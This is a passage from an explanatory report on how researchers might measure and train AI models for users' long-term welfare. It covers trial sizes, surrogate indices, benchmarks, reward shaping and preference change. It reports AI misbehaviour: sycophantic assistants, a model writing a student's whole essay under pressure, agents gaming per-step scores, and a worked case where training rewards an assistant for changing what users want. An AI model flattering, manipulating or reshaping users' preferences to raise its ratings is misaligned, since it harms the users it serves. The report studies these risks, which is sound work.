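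People may also need a skill to supervise the AI. The programmers who learned with AI were weakest at finding errors, the skill they would need to catch the AI's mistakes. Denton and colleagues point out that the expertise people lose by relying on AI is what they need to use it well. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that experienced professionals direct AI well because they developed their judgment without it. If fewer juniors develop that judgment, there may be too few experts to replace these professionals.

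The argument that people need their own skills to check AI's answers becomes weaker as AI makes fewer mistakes. A student needed to know some mathematics to use a chatbot that was wrong half the time, but the models of December 2026 are far more reliable at school mathematics than GPT-4 was. The argument still holds for work where errors are serious and hard to spot, though even there, not everyone who uses AI needs to be able to check it, as long as enough people can.

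Some skills are also the basis for others. Grace Liu and colleagues argue that although a calculator can do fractions, students who never understand them cannot go on to algebra. Persistence may be even more important, because people need it to learn almost anything. But the experiments tested persistence only on the same kind of task that people had just done with AI, so we don't know whether someone who gives up sooner on fractions would also give up sooner on learning the piano.

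Finally, people may value a skill for itself. Caosun and Aral include this in their model as a benefit to the worker that the employer ignores, such as being able to understand things independently or work on side projects. A skill can also help someone change jobs, so losing it would hurt a software engineer more in a city with many employers than in a town with only one. Someone who never wanted to write code and only needs a working program may lose nothing by letting the AI write it.

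## How can welfare over months or years be measured?

The most reliable way to learn how an assistant affects people over months is to randomly assign them different versions and compare how they are doing at the end. This is slow and expensive. The effects are probably small, so a trial may need thousands of people, and the developer may replace the assistant before the trial ends. Researchers can instead predict later outcomes from early ones, or score the assistant's replies without following any users, but both shortcuts can give badly wrong results.

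### What to measure

Anderson and colleagues propose measuring longer-term welfare by contacting consenting users days or weeks after a conversation and asking about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. These users know more than someone who has just read a reply, but regret also depends on luck. If good advice works out 80% of the time and bad advice 50%, 20 of every 100 people who followed the good advice may still regret it. One person's regret is therefore weak evidence, but a difference in regret rates between two large groups is strong evidence. People also cannot regret missing an option they never heard about, such as the cheaper dishwasher in the hindsight experiment. If the assistant has changed what someone wants, they will judge its advice by their new wishes.

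Anderson and colleagues also suggest two established questionnaires. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate how much they agree with five statements, such as "The conditions of my life are excellent". The PERMA Profiler scores positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment separately, so it can show that someone is achieving more while their relationships get worse. Both questionnaires are so broad that a new job or an illness can easily hide an assistant's effect, so they suit comparisons between large groups better than judgments about one user.

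Progress towards a person's own goals is a more specific measure. A user might say in January that they want to change careers, and report in June how far they have got. This allows for differences between people, but it penalises an assistant that talks someone out of a bad plan and rewards one that steers people towards easy goals.

Researchers can also record what people do outside the chat, such as how long they spend with friends, how well they sleep or whether they stay employed. These records depend less on how people feel about the assistant, but they need interpretation, since seeing less of a friend is a loss for most people but a relief for someone whose friend treats them badly.

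Finally, researchers can take the assistant away and test what people can do alone, as in the experiments on mathematics and programming. This reveals lost skills, but it understates the value of an assistant that people will nearly always have.

Using all five measures gives a fuller picture but raises the chance of a false positive. If a trial tests 20 unrelated outcomes and the assistant affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. Researchers therefore need to name their main outcome before they see the results.

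### Trials, holdout groups and deactivation

In a randomised trial with follow-up, researchers assign people to assistants at random, so the groups should differ only by chance at the start. The trials of flattering and friendly AI described earlier worked this way, but lasted a month or less.

Online companies routinely run randomised trials, which they call A/B tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and these typically last three days to three months.

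Some companies measure long-term effects with a holdout group, a random set of users who go without new features for a long time. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a nine-year experiment on advertising that Facebook's holdout group made possible. An AI company could likewise keep some users on a less agreeable assistant for a year and survey everyone at the end. The results would help the company choose between assistants, but they wouldn't show whether people would be better off without one.

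A deactivation experiment can measure how a product affects welfare by paying people to stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks in 2018. The group's well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with users who kept their accounts. Such experiments miss anyone who won't give up the product for the money on offer, and these may be the people who depend on it most. Four weeks may also be too short to undo the effects of years of use.

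All these designs leave open whether a person who has used a flattering assistant for three months is different because of those three months or because the assistant is still flattering them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated the same two effects when it studied whether people learn to ignore search ads. Two random groups saw different ads, usually for about three months, and then both saw the same ads. Any difference that remained had to come from a change in the people.

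The same design would work for assistants. Researchers would give one group of users a flattering version and another group a franker one for three months, then switch everyone to the same version and count how often each group asked for reassurance. A lasting difference between the groups would be direct evidence that the assistant had changed the users' state.

Because these results arrive only after the switch, Google added a second comparison. Every day, it showed the new ads to a fresh random set of people who normally saw the old ones, and compared them with people who had been seeing the new ads for weeks. Both groups saw the same ads that day, so Google could track how habits changed during the trial.

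### How many people a trial needs

Small effects are easily lost among the ordinary differences between people. For a trial with two equal groups, the number needed in each is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power).

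| True effect (standard deviations) | People needed in each group at the end | People to recruit for each group if 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 560 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,240 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 8,970 |
| 0.025 | 25,100 | 35,900 |

Halving the size of the effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Detecting an effect as large as that of deactivating Facebook would take about 1,940 people in each group. The three-week trial of flattering AI had about 340 in each, if its four groups were equal. By this formula, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 0.21 standard deviations or larger.

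The bottom row matches the earlier example of a friendly AI that harms 5% of its users by half a standard deviation each. If researchers could recruit only those vulnerable users, they would need just 63 people in each group. But they would have to know in advance who is vulnerable, and the trial of flattering AI did not find larger effects among people with weaker social ties.

Measuring everyone's welfare at the start also reduces the number of people a study needs. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the starting score cuts that number by about half, and a study with 800 people in each group can detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

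Recruiting more people does not correct the bias that arises when those who leave a trial differ from those who stay. Suppose 20% of one group stops answering, and these people are doing half a standard deviation worse than the rest. The group would then look 0.1 standard deviations better off than it is, which is enough to hide the whole effect the trial was designed to detect. The error cancels if the other group loses similar people, but an assistant that harms its users may well change who stays.

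Developers have hundreds of millions of users, so they can easily fill the groups, but it is hard to get a representative share of them to answer questions months later. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments tend to include too many very active users, who may respond differently from everyone else.

A trial can also end before the effect has fully developed. According to Sigerson and colleagues, changes to how social media ranks posts may take about a month to reach half of their eventual effect on the number of daily visitors. If the gap between an effect and its final size halves every month, a two-week trial will measure 28% of the final effect and a three-month trial 88%. Nobody knows how long an assistant's effect on well-being takes to reach half its final size.

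### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

When waiting is impractical, researchers can use a surrogate index, which predicts a long-run outcome from several short-run measurements. Doctors do something similar when they judge a cancer treatment by whether tumours shrink. Athey, Chetty and colleagues explain in *The Surrogate Index* (2025) how to combine many early measures and when the result can be trusted.

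The method needs data from a randomised experiment that has measured only early outcomes, and older records that include the same early outcomes together with the late one.

1. Use the older records to work out how the early measures predict the late outcome.
2. Apply that prediction to each person in the experiment. The predicted value is the person's surrogate index.
3. Compare the average index in the treated group with the average in the control group. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

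In symbols, the index for a person with early measures s and background characteristics x is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

which is the average late outcome, Y, among people in the older records with the same early measures and background. If the relationships are straight lines, the estimated long-run effect is simply

γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …

Each Δ is the treatment's effect on one early measure, taken from the experiment. Each γ is the difference in the late outcome associated with one more point on that measure in the older records, holding the other measures constant.

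Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job programme for welfare recipients in California, which began as a randomised trial in the 1980s. In Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set aside those long-run results and tried to estimate them from early data, using records from three other places to learn how early outcomes relate to later ones.

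| Early data used | Effect on employment so far | Long-run effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |

The early gains faded, so the effect after 18 months was nearly twice the nine-year average. The index accounted for this and came close to the actual nine-year average. But it needed 18 months of data to do so, and with three months its estimate was far too low. The nine-year outcome was also unusually easy to predict, because it included employment in the first 18 months.

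A surrogate index for an assistant would be less secure. The method rests on three assumptions:

- The treatment was assigned at random, or as good as random.
- The treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures. This is called surrogacy.
- The early measures predict the late outcome equally well in the older records and in the experiment. This is called comparability.

A well-run experiment satisfies the first assumption. Athey and colleagues prove that the other two cannot be tested with the two sets of data, because the late outcomes of the people in the experiment are unknown.

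### How the prediction can get the sign wrong

Suppose that in a developer's past data, each extra point of user satisfaction goes with 0.5 points more welfare a year later. A new assistant raises satisfaction by 2 points. The surrogate index predicts a gain of

0.5 × 2 = +1

But the new assistant is such good company that people lose touch with their friends, which costs them 1.5 points of welfare. The true effect is

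1 − 1.5 = −0.5

The prediction is wrong because the assistant affected welfare in a way the early measure did not capture, so surrogacy failed. A larger experiment would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Sigerson and colleagues note that surrogate indices often have narrow margins of error, which do not account for this kind of mistake.

Measuring the missing route would solve the problem. Suppose people with the new assistant spend three fewer hours a week with friends, and past data link each hour with friends to 0.5 points of welfare. An index with both measures gives the correct result, 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. But the developer has to think of friendship before the experiment and then collect data on it.

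The figure of 0.5 may also overstate how much satisfaction adds to welfare. Contented people may be easier to please and may stay contented whatever the assistant does. If each point of satisfaction itself adds only 0.1 points of welfare, and the rest of the link reflects the kind of person who gives high ratings, the 2 extra points of satisfaction add 0.2 points of welfare rather than 1. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) is an attempt to extend the method to cases with hidden factors of this kind.

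Comparability can fail too. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on an advertisement, which may predict purchases well when the advertisements are informative, but not when they are clickbait that people click without buying anything. Similarly, users' satisfaction might predict their welfare while an assistant satisfies them by solving their problems, but stop predicting it once the assistant satisfies them through flattery.

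*Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests different early measures, namely changes in how much users feel autonomous, competent and connected to other people. These are probably better than satisfaction, since the harms people worry about include dependence, lost skills and isolation. But feeling competent can also mislead, as it did for the Turkish students with the AI tutor. These measures still need to be checked against what happens to people later.

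### What recommender systems measured

Social media and video platforms have tried to look beyond immediate reactions. They first designed their recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, to increase clicks, views and likes. Denton and colleagues describe how platforms turned to "long-term value" after seeing that these signals often didn't match users' longer-term interests. In practice, long-term value mostly meant retention, or whether people kept coming back.

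*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) divides such changes into three steps: a company chooses an outcome, finds a number to represent it, and adjusts the recommendations to raise that number. Here the company chose a better outcome, but the number still measured how the business was doing. Retention covers a longer period than a click, but it rises when a user can't stop scrolling and falls when a lonely user makes friends and leaves.

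Looking further ahead sometimes helped users. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that people became more or less willing to click on Google's search ads depending on the quality of the ads they had seen before. Short tests had suggested that more ads would bring in more money. The longer studies led Google to halve the number of ads in mobile search over two years, which was good for both users and the business.

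In a similar test, Facebook removed some quality controls, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, this group was more active than other users by most measures, and posts appeared on their screens about 0.4% more often. After two years, the group was less active. Facebook would have drawn the wrong conclusion from a one-month trial, even about its own interests.

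Such reversals seem to be rare. Most experts at the workshop thought short-run and long-run effects are usually in the same direction. Sigerson and colleagues cite a study of 200 Netflix experiments in which the results at two weeks and two months would have led to the same decision 95% of the time. They add that there is little systematic public evidence and that the exceptions tend to involve the quality of content, prices and aggressive attempts to make money.

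This is only mildly reassuring about assistants. Netflix compared an early business result with a later one, and two months is a short time. People who use a product more this week will probably use it more next month, but neither figure measures whether they are better off. The exceptions also occurred in matters of quality, which include flattery.

Surrogate indices have the same limitation. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that estimates from an index matched the effects on actual revenue over 18 months. A company can check revenue predictions by waiting, because it automatically records revenue for every customer, but it has no such record of well-being. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) calls long-term well-being "a major open problem" for the field, which has not settled how to define it, measure it in a working product, or optimise for it over months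 or years.

### Well-being benchmarks and simulated users

Since 2025, several groups have published benchmarks, or standard tests, of whether AI models support human well-being. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on 1,229 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances, and faith. Other language models, acting as experts in each area, graded the open-ended answers. The best model scored 72 out of 100.

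The overall score is a geometric mean, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. A model that scores 90 in six areas and 10 in the seventh would have an average of 79 but a geometric mean of 66. The choice of areas therefore matters a great deal. Gloo, the company that directed the research, added faith to a list that came mainly from researchers at Harvard, so a model that handles religion poorly will lose marks even if its user has no interest in religion.

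Most such benchmarks grade one answer at a time. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) used six-turn conversations in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They combined 26 benchmarks into 809 measures of behaviour, such as whether a model encourages users to think for themselves. For each measure, a language model played a teenager and an adult in three situations each and talked to ten models, making 48,540 conversations in total. Another model then judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

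On average, the models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. Their scores varied much more on avoiding harm, from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. Claude first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the entire essay and described it as "ready to paste in".

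With simulated users, researchers can put every model in the same situations and test a new one within days, without hurting anyone. However, these simulated users were told to push the models into failing, so the scores are not estimates of how often these failures happen in everyday use.

The grading is also less certain than one might assume from a single score. The AI judge matched the majority view of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but the experts often disagreed with each other. On four measures that several of them rated, two experts gave the same verdict 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the measure.

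Above all, a simulated user has no later life, so it cannot lose touch with a friend or fail an exam next month. ImpactBench is good evidence about how assistants behave, but it assumes that the behaviour changes people and leaves them worse off. For example, the benchmark counts completing a student's work without teaching them as harmful, even if the student will never need the skill. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that the long-term consequences are unknown.

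Researchers could test these assumptions by treating benchmark scores as early measures in a surrogate index. They would randomly assign people to assistants with different scores and follow them for a year. Sigerson and colleagues point out that learning an index from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as the index has parts. An index that gives each of the 809 measures its own weight would therefore need at least 809 long experiments, while one that uses six summary scores, for helpful and harmful behaviour in each of the benchmark's three broad areas, would need at least six.

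### Attribution, privacy and changing models

Denton and colleagues note that long-run outcomes are hard to trace to a particular behaviour of a model because so much else affects people at the same time. Random assignment balances these influences between groups on average, but even in a large, long trial, participants may use other assistants.

Suppose an assistant lowers its users' welfare by 0.1 standard deviations, but only 80% of the people assigned to it use it, while 40% of the control group use a similar one. The groups differ in use by 40 percentage points, so the average difference in welfare shrinks to 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting it would take about 9,800 people in each group, compared with 1,570 for a difference of 0.1.

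Privacy limits what researchers can collect. The outcomes that matter most, such as friendships, sleep and mental health, lie outside the chat, and a company that tracked them would know even more about its users. Anderson and colleagues accept this objection and call for follow-ups that are voluntary and collect as little as possible. They argue that the present situation is worse, because companies already shape people's lives by optimising for engagement and nobody audits the results. But voluntary follow-ups may give a skewed picture, because people who agree to them may differ from those who refuse. An independent research group could hold the answers and give the developer only averages, which would ease the worry about surveillance, but the sample could still be unrepresentative.

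Assistants also change before long studies can finish. In a hypothetical six-month trial, an assistant lowers welfare by 0.03 standard deviations a month for three months. The developer then replaces it with a version that raises welfare by 0.01 a month. The trial ends with a total loss of 0.06, although the version now in use is helping people. Sigerson and colleagues describe the same difficulty on online platforms, where a long experiment often measures a series of changes instead of a single product.

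A developer could keep the original version of the assistant running for the people in the trial. This would give a clear answer about that version, but participants would miss later improvements, including safety fixes, and the answer might come after everyone else had switched to a newer version. Alternatively, new groups could join every few months, letting researchers compare people who started with different versions.

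Anderson and colleagues recommend repeating the same well-being tests after every major update. Only quick tests of behaviour are fast enough for this schedule, so developers will have to rely on them for most decisions. Occasional long trials could then show which of those behaviours predict how people fare. A finding about a behaviour, such as repeated reassurance, may stay useful after the model tested has been replaced.

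## How could an assistant be trained for later welfare?

Developers could train an assistant on reports or predictions of how its users fare weeks or months later. The two main obstacles are that a late outcome doesn't show which replies led to it, and that an assistant rewarded for people's later ratings can raise those ratings by changing what people want. Recent experiments have rewarded whole conversations instead of single replies, but they used simulated users and did not measure later welfare.

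### Sharing one outcome among many replies

Suppose an assistant gives someone 300 replies over three months, and the person then reports feeling clearer about their relationship. Some replies probably helped and others did harm, but the developer has only one report for all 300. Working out how much each reply contributed is called credit assignment.

The simplest approach is to give every reply the same credit. With enough users this can work, because helpful replies will appear more often in the records of people who end up doing well. But if one kind of reply improves the outcome by 0.01 standard deviations, the formula for trial size given earlier requires about 157,000 people who received it and as many who did not. The developer would also have to vary the replies at random. Otherwise, people with milder problems might receive different replies and do better anyway.

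Developers can avoid the problem by scoring each step separately, but steps often affect one another. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes AI agents that managed simulated businesses. When researchers trained agents to score well each day on restocking single items, the scores rose but profit over 90 days fell. Orders carried minimum dispatch fees, stock aged over several days, and every purchase drew on the same cash, so a decision that looked good for one item could be bad for the business. The researchers could see the failure because they measured profit, but developers usually have no such measure of users' welfare.

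### Three signals, from cheap to costly

Anderson and colleagues suggest three signals for training an assistant on longer-term outcomes. The easiest to apply is a set of markers that a grader can score on a single reply. They chose these markers because psychologists have linked them to well-being. A grader could check whether the reply helps the user live with uncertainty, invites them to consider someone else's view, or comforts them without endorsing their interpretation. The reply "They're probably just busy" would score poorly on uncertainty, because it settles a question that the evidence leaves open.

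An AI grader could score millions of replies this way, but researchers would first have to show that the markers predict outcomes people care about. Training on a marker can also make it less meaningful. An assistant might learn to end every reply with "How might they see it?", which would score well without helping anyone.

A more expensive option is a value model, a program that predicts how a conversation will turn out from the part that has already happened. Developers would build it from past conversations with known outcomes, then score each new reply by how much it raises or lowers the prediction. They would need to follow up with only some users, but could score every reply. Like a surrogate index, the prediction can be wrong if it misses one of the ways the assistant affects people.

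Comparisons of whole conversations or longer histories are the most expensive signal to collect. Developers would train the assistant towards those that ended in less regret or greater clarity, without deciding which reply caused the outcome. But they would have to wait for the outcomes, and they would need many users. OpenAI's 2022 reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts, and making that many comparisons, each with a different pair of users, would mean following 66,000 people.

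Luck would also make many of these comparisons misleading. In the earlier example, good advice worked out 80% of the time and bad advice 50%. If developers compare pairs of people, one given good advice and the other bad, the person given good advice does better in 40% of pairs and the person given bad advice in 10%, with no difference in the rest. One in five of the comparisons that show a difference would therefore favour the bad advice.

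Anderson and colleagues want separate targets for qualities such as truthfulness and support for the user's agency, with firm limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation, rather than one combined score. A firm limit would prevent an assistant from making up for manipulation by being more helpful elsewhere, as it could if manipulation only lowered a single score.

### Shaping the reward

Potential-based shaping is a way to use a value model without changing which behaviour earns the most reward overall. Let s be the situation before a reply, s′ the situation after it, and Φ(s) the value model's prediction in situation s. The developer adds this amount to the reward for the reply:

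F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is how much each step counts compared with the step before.

In an invented example, a conversation has three replies and ends with the user reporting a clarity of 7 out of 10. Here γ is 1, and the prediction is zero after the conversation ends because nothing remains to predict.

| Reply | Prediction before | Prediction after | Reward without shaping | Reward with shaping |
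|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the user has noticed | 5 | 6 | 0 | +1 |
| Says not to worry | 6 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Suggests asking the partner directly | 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 − 4 = +3 |
| Total | | | 7 | 2 |

Without shaping, the assistant receives no reward until the end, whereas with shaping it loses reward as soon as it gives the unhelpful reassurance. The two totals differ by 5, the prediction before the first reply, and the assistant's replies can't change that number. The way of replying that earns the most reward without shaping therefore also earns the most with it.

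This holds even if the value model is wrong. Suppose it had predicted 8 after the reassurance instead of 4. The three rewards would be +1, +2 and −1, which still add up to 2. The reassurance would get credit it did not deserve, and training would probably take longer, but the best behaviour would be the same. In practice, developers stop training before an assistant reaches that behaviour, so bad predictions can still affect the result.

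The developer has to reward the change in the prediction, not the prediction itself. If the reward for each reply equaled the current prediction, the assistant would learn to prolong conversations, because ten replies at a steady 6 would earn 60, while solving the problem in two replies might earn 14.

Shaping doesn't help developers choose the goal. If the final 7 measures how pleased the user feels, shaping will only help the assistant learn faster how to please people. Anderson and colleagues say that developers still have to specify the long-term objective.

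### Rewarding whole conversations

Simulated users make it easier to reward whole conversations, provided they behave like real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with different simulated users. Each conversation lasted up to five exchanges, and two AI judges then each scored it from 0 to 10. The judges had access to the user's goal, but the assistant had to infer it from the messages.

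The researchers made one simulated user by instructing a language model to play a person, and another by training the same model on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. They then asked 283 people to compare the resulting assistants.

The assistant trained with the role-playing model did no better than the original, winning 51% of comparisons, although its rewards had risen during training. The assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58% of comparisons with the original and 57% with the other trained assistant. Suh and colleagues think the role-playing model was too predictable to prepare the assistant for real users, who can be confusing or frustrated.

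Training with a larger version of the realistic user raised the assistant's win rate against the original from 68% to 75% on an automated test, while a larger role-playing model did not help. Compared with the assistant trained with the role-playing model, the one trained with the realistic user had its largest gains in creative writing, role play and editing. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding.

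The study shows that developers can train on a score for a whole conversation and produce an assistant that real people prefer. But preference at the end of a conversation is still immediate approval. Training for later welfare would require a simulator that predicts what happens to the user over the following months, which is much harder than predicting their next message. The hindsight simulation described earlier mainly had to predict whether a product would meet a customer's need.

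### Checking later effects before release

A developer could also set a more modest goal and require evidence that a new version doesn't make later outcomes worse. The algorithm in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, ELF, does this for decisions such as loans. It works in four steps:

1. Collect past records. Each one includes information about a person, the decision that the old model made, the probability of that decision, and a later effect, such as the person's savings rate two years on.
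2. Use some of the records to train a candidate model.
3. Use the remaining records to estimate the later effects the candidate would have had, with a margin of error.
4. Return the candidate only if even the pessimistic end of the estimate meets the target. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The third step is possible because ELF gives each record a weight:

weight = (candidate's chance of making that decision) ÷ (old model's chance of making it)

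Suppose the old model lent to half of the applicants of a certain kind and the candidate model would lend to 80%. Each borrower's record gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and each refused applicant's record gets 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. If savings rates later rose by 5 percentage points among borrowers and 1 point among refused applicants, the average gain under the old model was 3 points. The estimated average gain under the candidate model is 0.5 × 1.6 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 4.2 points.

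The user of ELF sets the highest acceptable chance that it returns a model that misses the target, such as 10%. The researchers prove that the actual chance is no higher than this if certain assumptions hold. With enough data, ELF will also find a suitable model if one exists.

They tested ELF on records of young people in American foster care, using a model that predicted who would find full-time work. The new model had to have a better later effect than the old one for both Black and white youths. In an experiment with 500 trials, every model that ELF returned met this requirement. Methods that enforced static criteria always failed to meet it for Black youths.

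Because ELF was cautious, its models were 83% accurate with 1,000 records, compared with over 90% for the other methods. Even with about 4,100 records, it returned no model 9% of the time. The researchers also generated the later effects with a formula in which a favourable prediction directly helped the person, so the experiment tested the algorithm rather than any real foster care policy.

The same guarantee would be hard to obtain for an assistant's individual replies. ELF assumes that a decision has the same effect whichever model makes it, but the effect of a reassuring reply may depend on how many reassuring replies came before it. The weights would also multiply over a long history. If a new version were 10% more likely than the old one to give each of 100 recorded replies, that user's record would have a weight of about 13,800. A few such records could dominate the estimate and make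 its margin of error very large.

ELF also requires the world to stay the same from when the records are collected until the new model is used. The researchers warn that this becomes less realistic when later effects take years to appear. ELF is also less likely to return a model when decisions have little effect compared with everything else in a person's life, which seems to be usual for assistants.

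A developer could make the task easier by treating an assistant's whole style as one decision. The developer might randomly give some users a franker style for three months, record how they fared, and use ELF to choose a style for different kinds of user. If ELF found no solution, the developer would keep the current version. ELF's guarantee would cover only average effects on groups the developer had named, so a few users could still be much worse off.

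### The incentive to change the user

All these methods need a measure of how well things turned out. If that measure is the user's later rating, an assistant can raise it by changing the user, as in the earlier examples of Alice's diet and Bob's conspiracy theories. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training rewards any replies that lead to higher ratings.

Suppose an assistant gets a rating of 6 each week if it helps someone pursue an ambitious goal. If it instead talks the person into giving up the goal, it gets a 2 each week for the first four weeks, while they resist, and a 7 each week once they have accepted the change.

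| Weeks counted | Total from helping with the goal | Total from changing the person |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 72 | 64 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 |
| 52 | 312 | 344 |

Beyond 20 weeks, changing the person earns a higher total rating. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple setting in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the average rating after the change can be higher than the best average available without it, a system that counts ratings for long enough will do best by making the change. A large initial loss in ratings only means the system must count ratings for longer before the change is worthwhile.

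An assistant that holds to a person's original wishes can still harm them later. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. If his AI assistant encourages him, he becomes a poet and comes to hate it. An assistant that satisfied his original wishes as fully as possible would push him into that life and keep him there, however unhappy he was.

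In another example, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a man called Charlie while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. It may then encourage those patterns, although Charlie might otherwise have come to question them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find faults in all of them. These five differ in whose judgement counts:

| Whose judgement counts | Main fault |
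|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| The user at the end | Ignores what the user wanted before |
| The user at the start | Can hold the user to wishes they would have outgrown |
| The user as they would have become without the assistant | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still push them in bad directions |
| Every version of the user | May allow the assistant to do nothing at all |

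### The case for a short horizon

Some researchers would count reward only over a short period, or horizon, so that an assistant gains nothing from changing people. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons this can help. First, a system cannot learn during training to influence people in ways that take longer than its horizon, so if its reward covers only one conversation, it cannot learn a plan that takes 50 conversations. Second, a short horizon leaves no time to make up for the initial loss of reward from influencing people, as in the 12-week row above.

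However, a short horizon makes the assistant ignore delayed harm, which is the problem training for later welfare is meant to solve. It also fails to prevent influence that earns reward within a single step, such as clickbait and flattery.

It can be hard to tell whether a system's horizon is really short. A company might reward only individual replies in training but choose which versions to release by how many users return after three months. Over many releases, the company would be selecting for long-term influence on users, even though no round of training rewarded that influence.

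### Designs that might avoid both problems

A developer can measure long-term effects without giving the assistant long-term rewards. Researchers could run year-long trials to find out which kinds of reply help people, and developers could then reward those kinds one reply at a time. The markers proposed by Anderson and colleagues would work this way once trials had confirmed them. Changing what the user wants next month would not increase the assistant's reward, because the reward would not include any later rating.

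The developer's choices could still bring the incentive back. If the trials measured satisfaction, replies that lower people's expectations would score well, and the developer would then train the assistant to give more of them. The trials would need to measure outcomes that are harder to change by persuasion, such as whether students can pass an exam without AI or people have paid off their debts. No single outcome of this kind covers all of welfare, so the developer would need several.

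Graders would also have to see the conversation history, so that they could mark down the twentieth reassuring reply in a month. Anderson and colleagues want assistants to watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, and lost sleep. The assistant could then slow down, point out the pattern, and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help.

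Developers could save time by adding such a feature without changing how they train the model. Anderson and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because the feature would have to keep counteracting the model's training to please.

Carroll and colleagues propose that an assistant should influence a person only in ways that every version of that person, before and after the change, would prefer to having no assistant. A mathematics tutor might meet this standard, since a student could be glad of the lessons both before and after learning to enjoy the subject. Turning a user into a conspiracy theorist would not, because the user's original self would object. But people's earlier and later selves often disagree, and in several of the paper's examples the only policy that meets the standard is to do nothing. Refusing all influence would be no better, because people go to tutors and therapists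 to change.

Rewarding single replies based on the results of long trials seems the most practical of these designs, because it fits how developers already train assistants. But the trials are slow and expensive, and the method doesn't remove the problem completely. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

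### What OpenAI and Anthropic aim for

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage from the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they did not anticipate, while one that "privately decides" what they really want undermines their agency. The model should consider how users might respond to facts they have overlooked. If someone might regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can say so but should leave the decision to them.

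Under the 2026 version, models should also strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This is more ambitious than OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which aims to maximise users' autonomy and their freedom to customise the tool. A student who receives a finished essay has used the tool freely but may be no better at writing. Mowshowitz still considers the two versions similar overall, and complains that many of the new examples are easy cases that don't teach a model what to do in difficult ones.

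OpenAI has said little about how it will train models to meet these aims. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. The company says it is exploring new training methods and will share results later.

OpenAI has described testing its models with difficult prompts for each principle in the Model Spec. In its account of the 2025 sycophancy episode, OpenAI called its formal pre-release evaluations a "proxy" for how useful a model is to users and said it supplements them with the expert testing described earlier. All of these tests measure how a model behaves, not what later happens to its users.

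A published aim also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models against their developers' published rules, found compliance gaps of up to 20%. It also notes that the flattering GPT-4o update went against OpenAI's specification.

Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid encouraging reliance that people would not endorse on reflection. Anthropic has disclosed more about behaviour in real conversations, including the rates of sycophancy and the signs of disempowerment described earlier, but its classifiers also assess only the transcript. Neither company reports in these documents how its users were doing months later.

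## Who decides what is good for the user?

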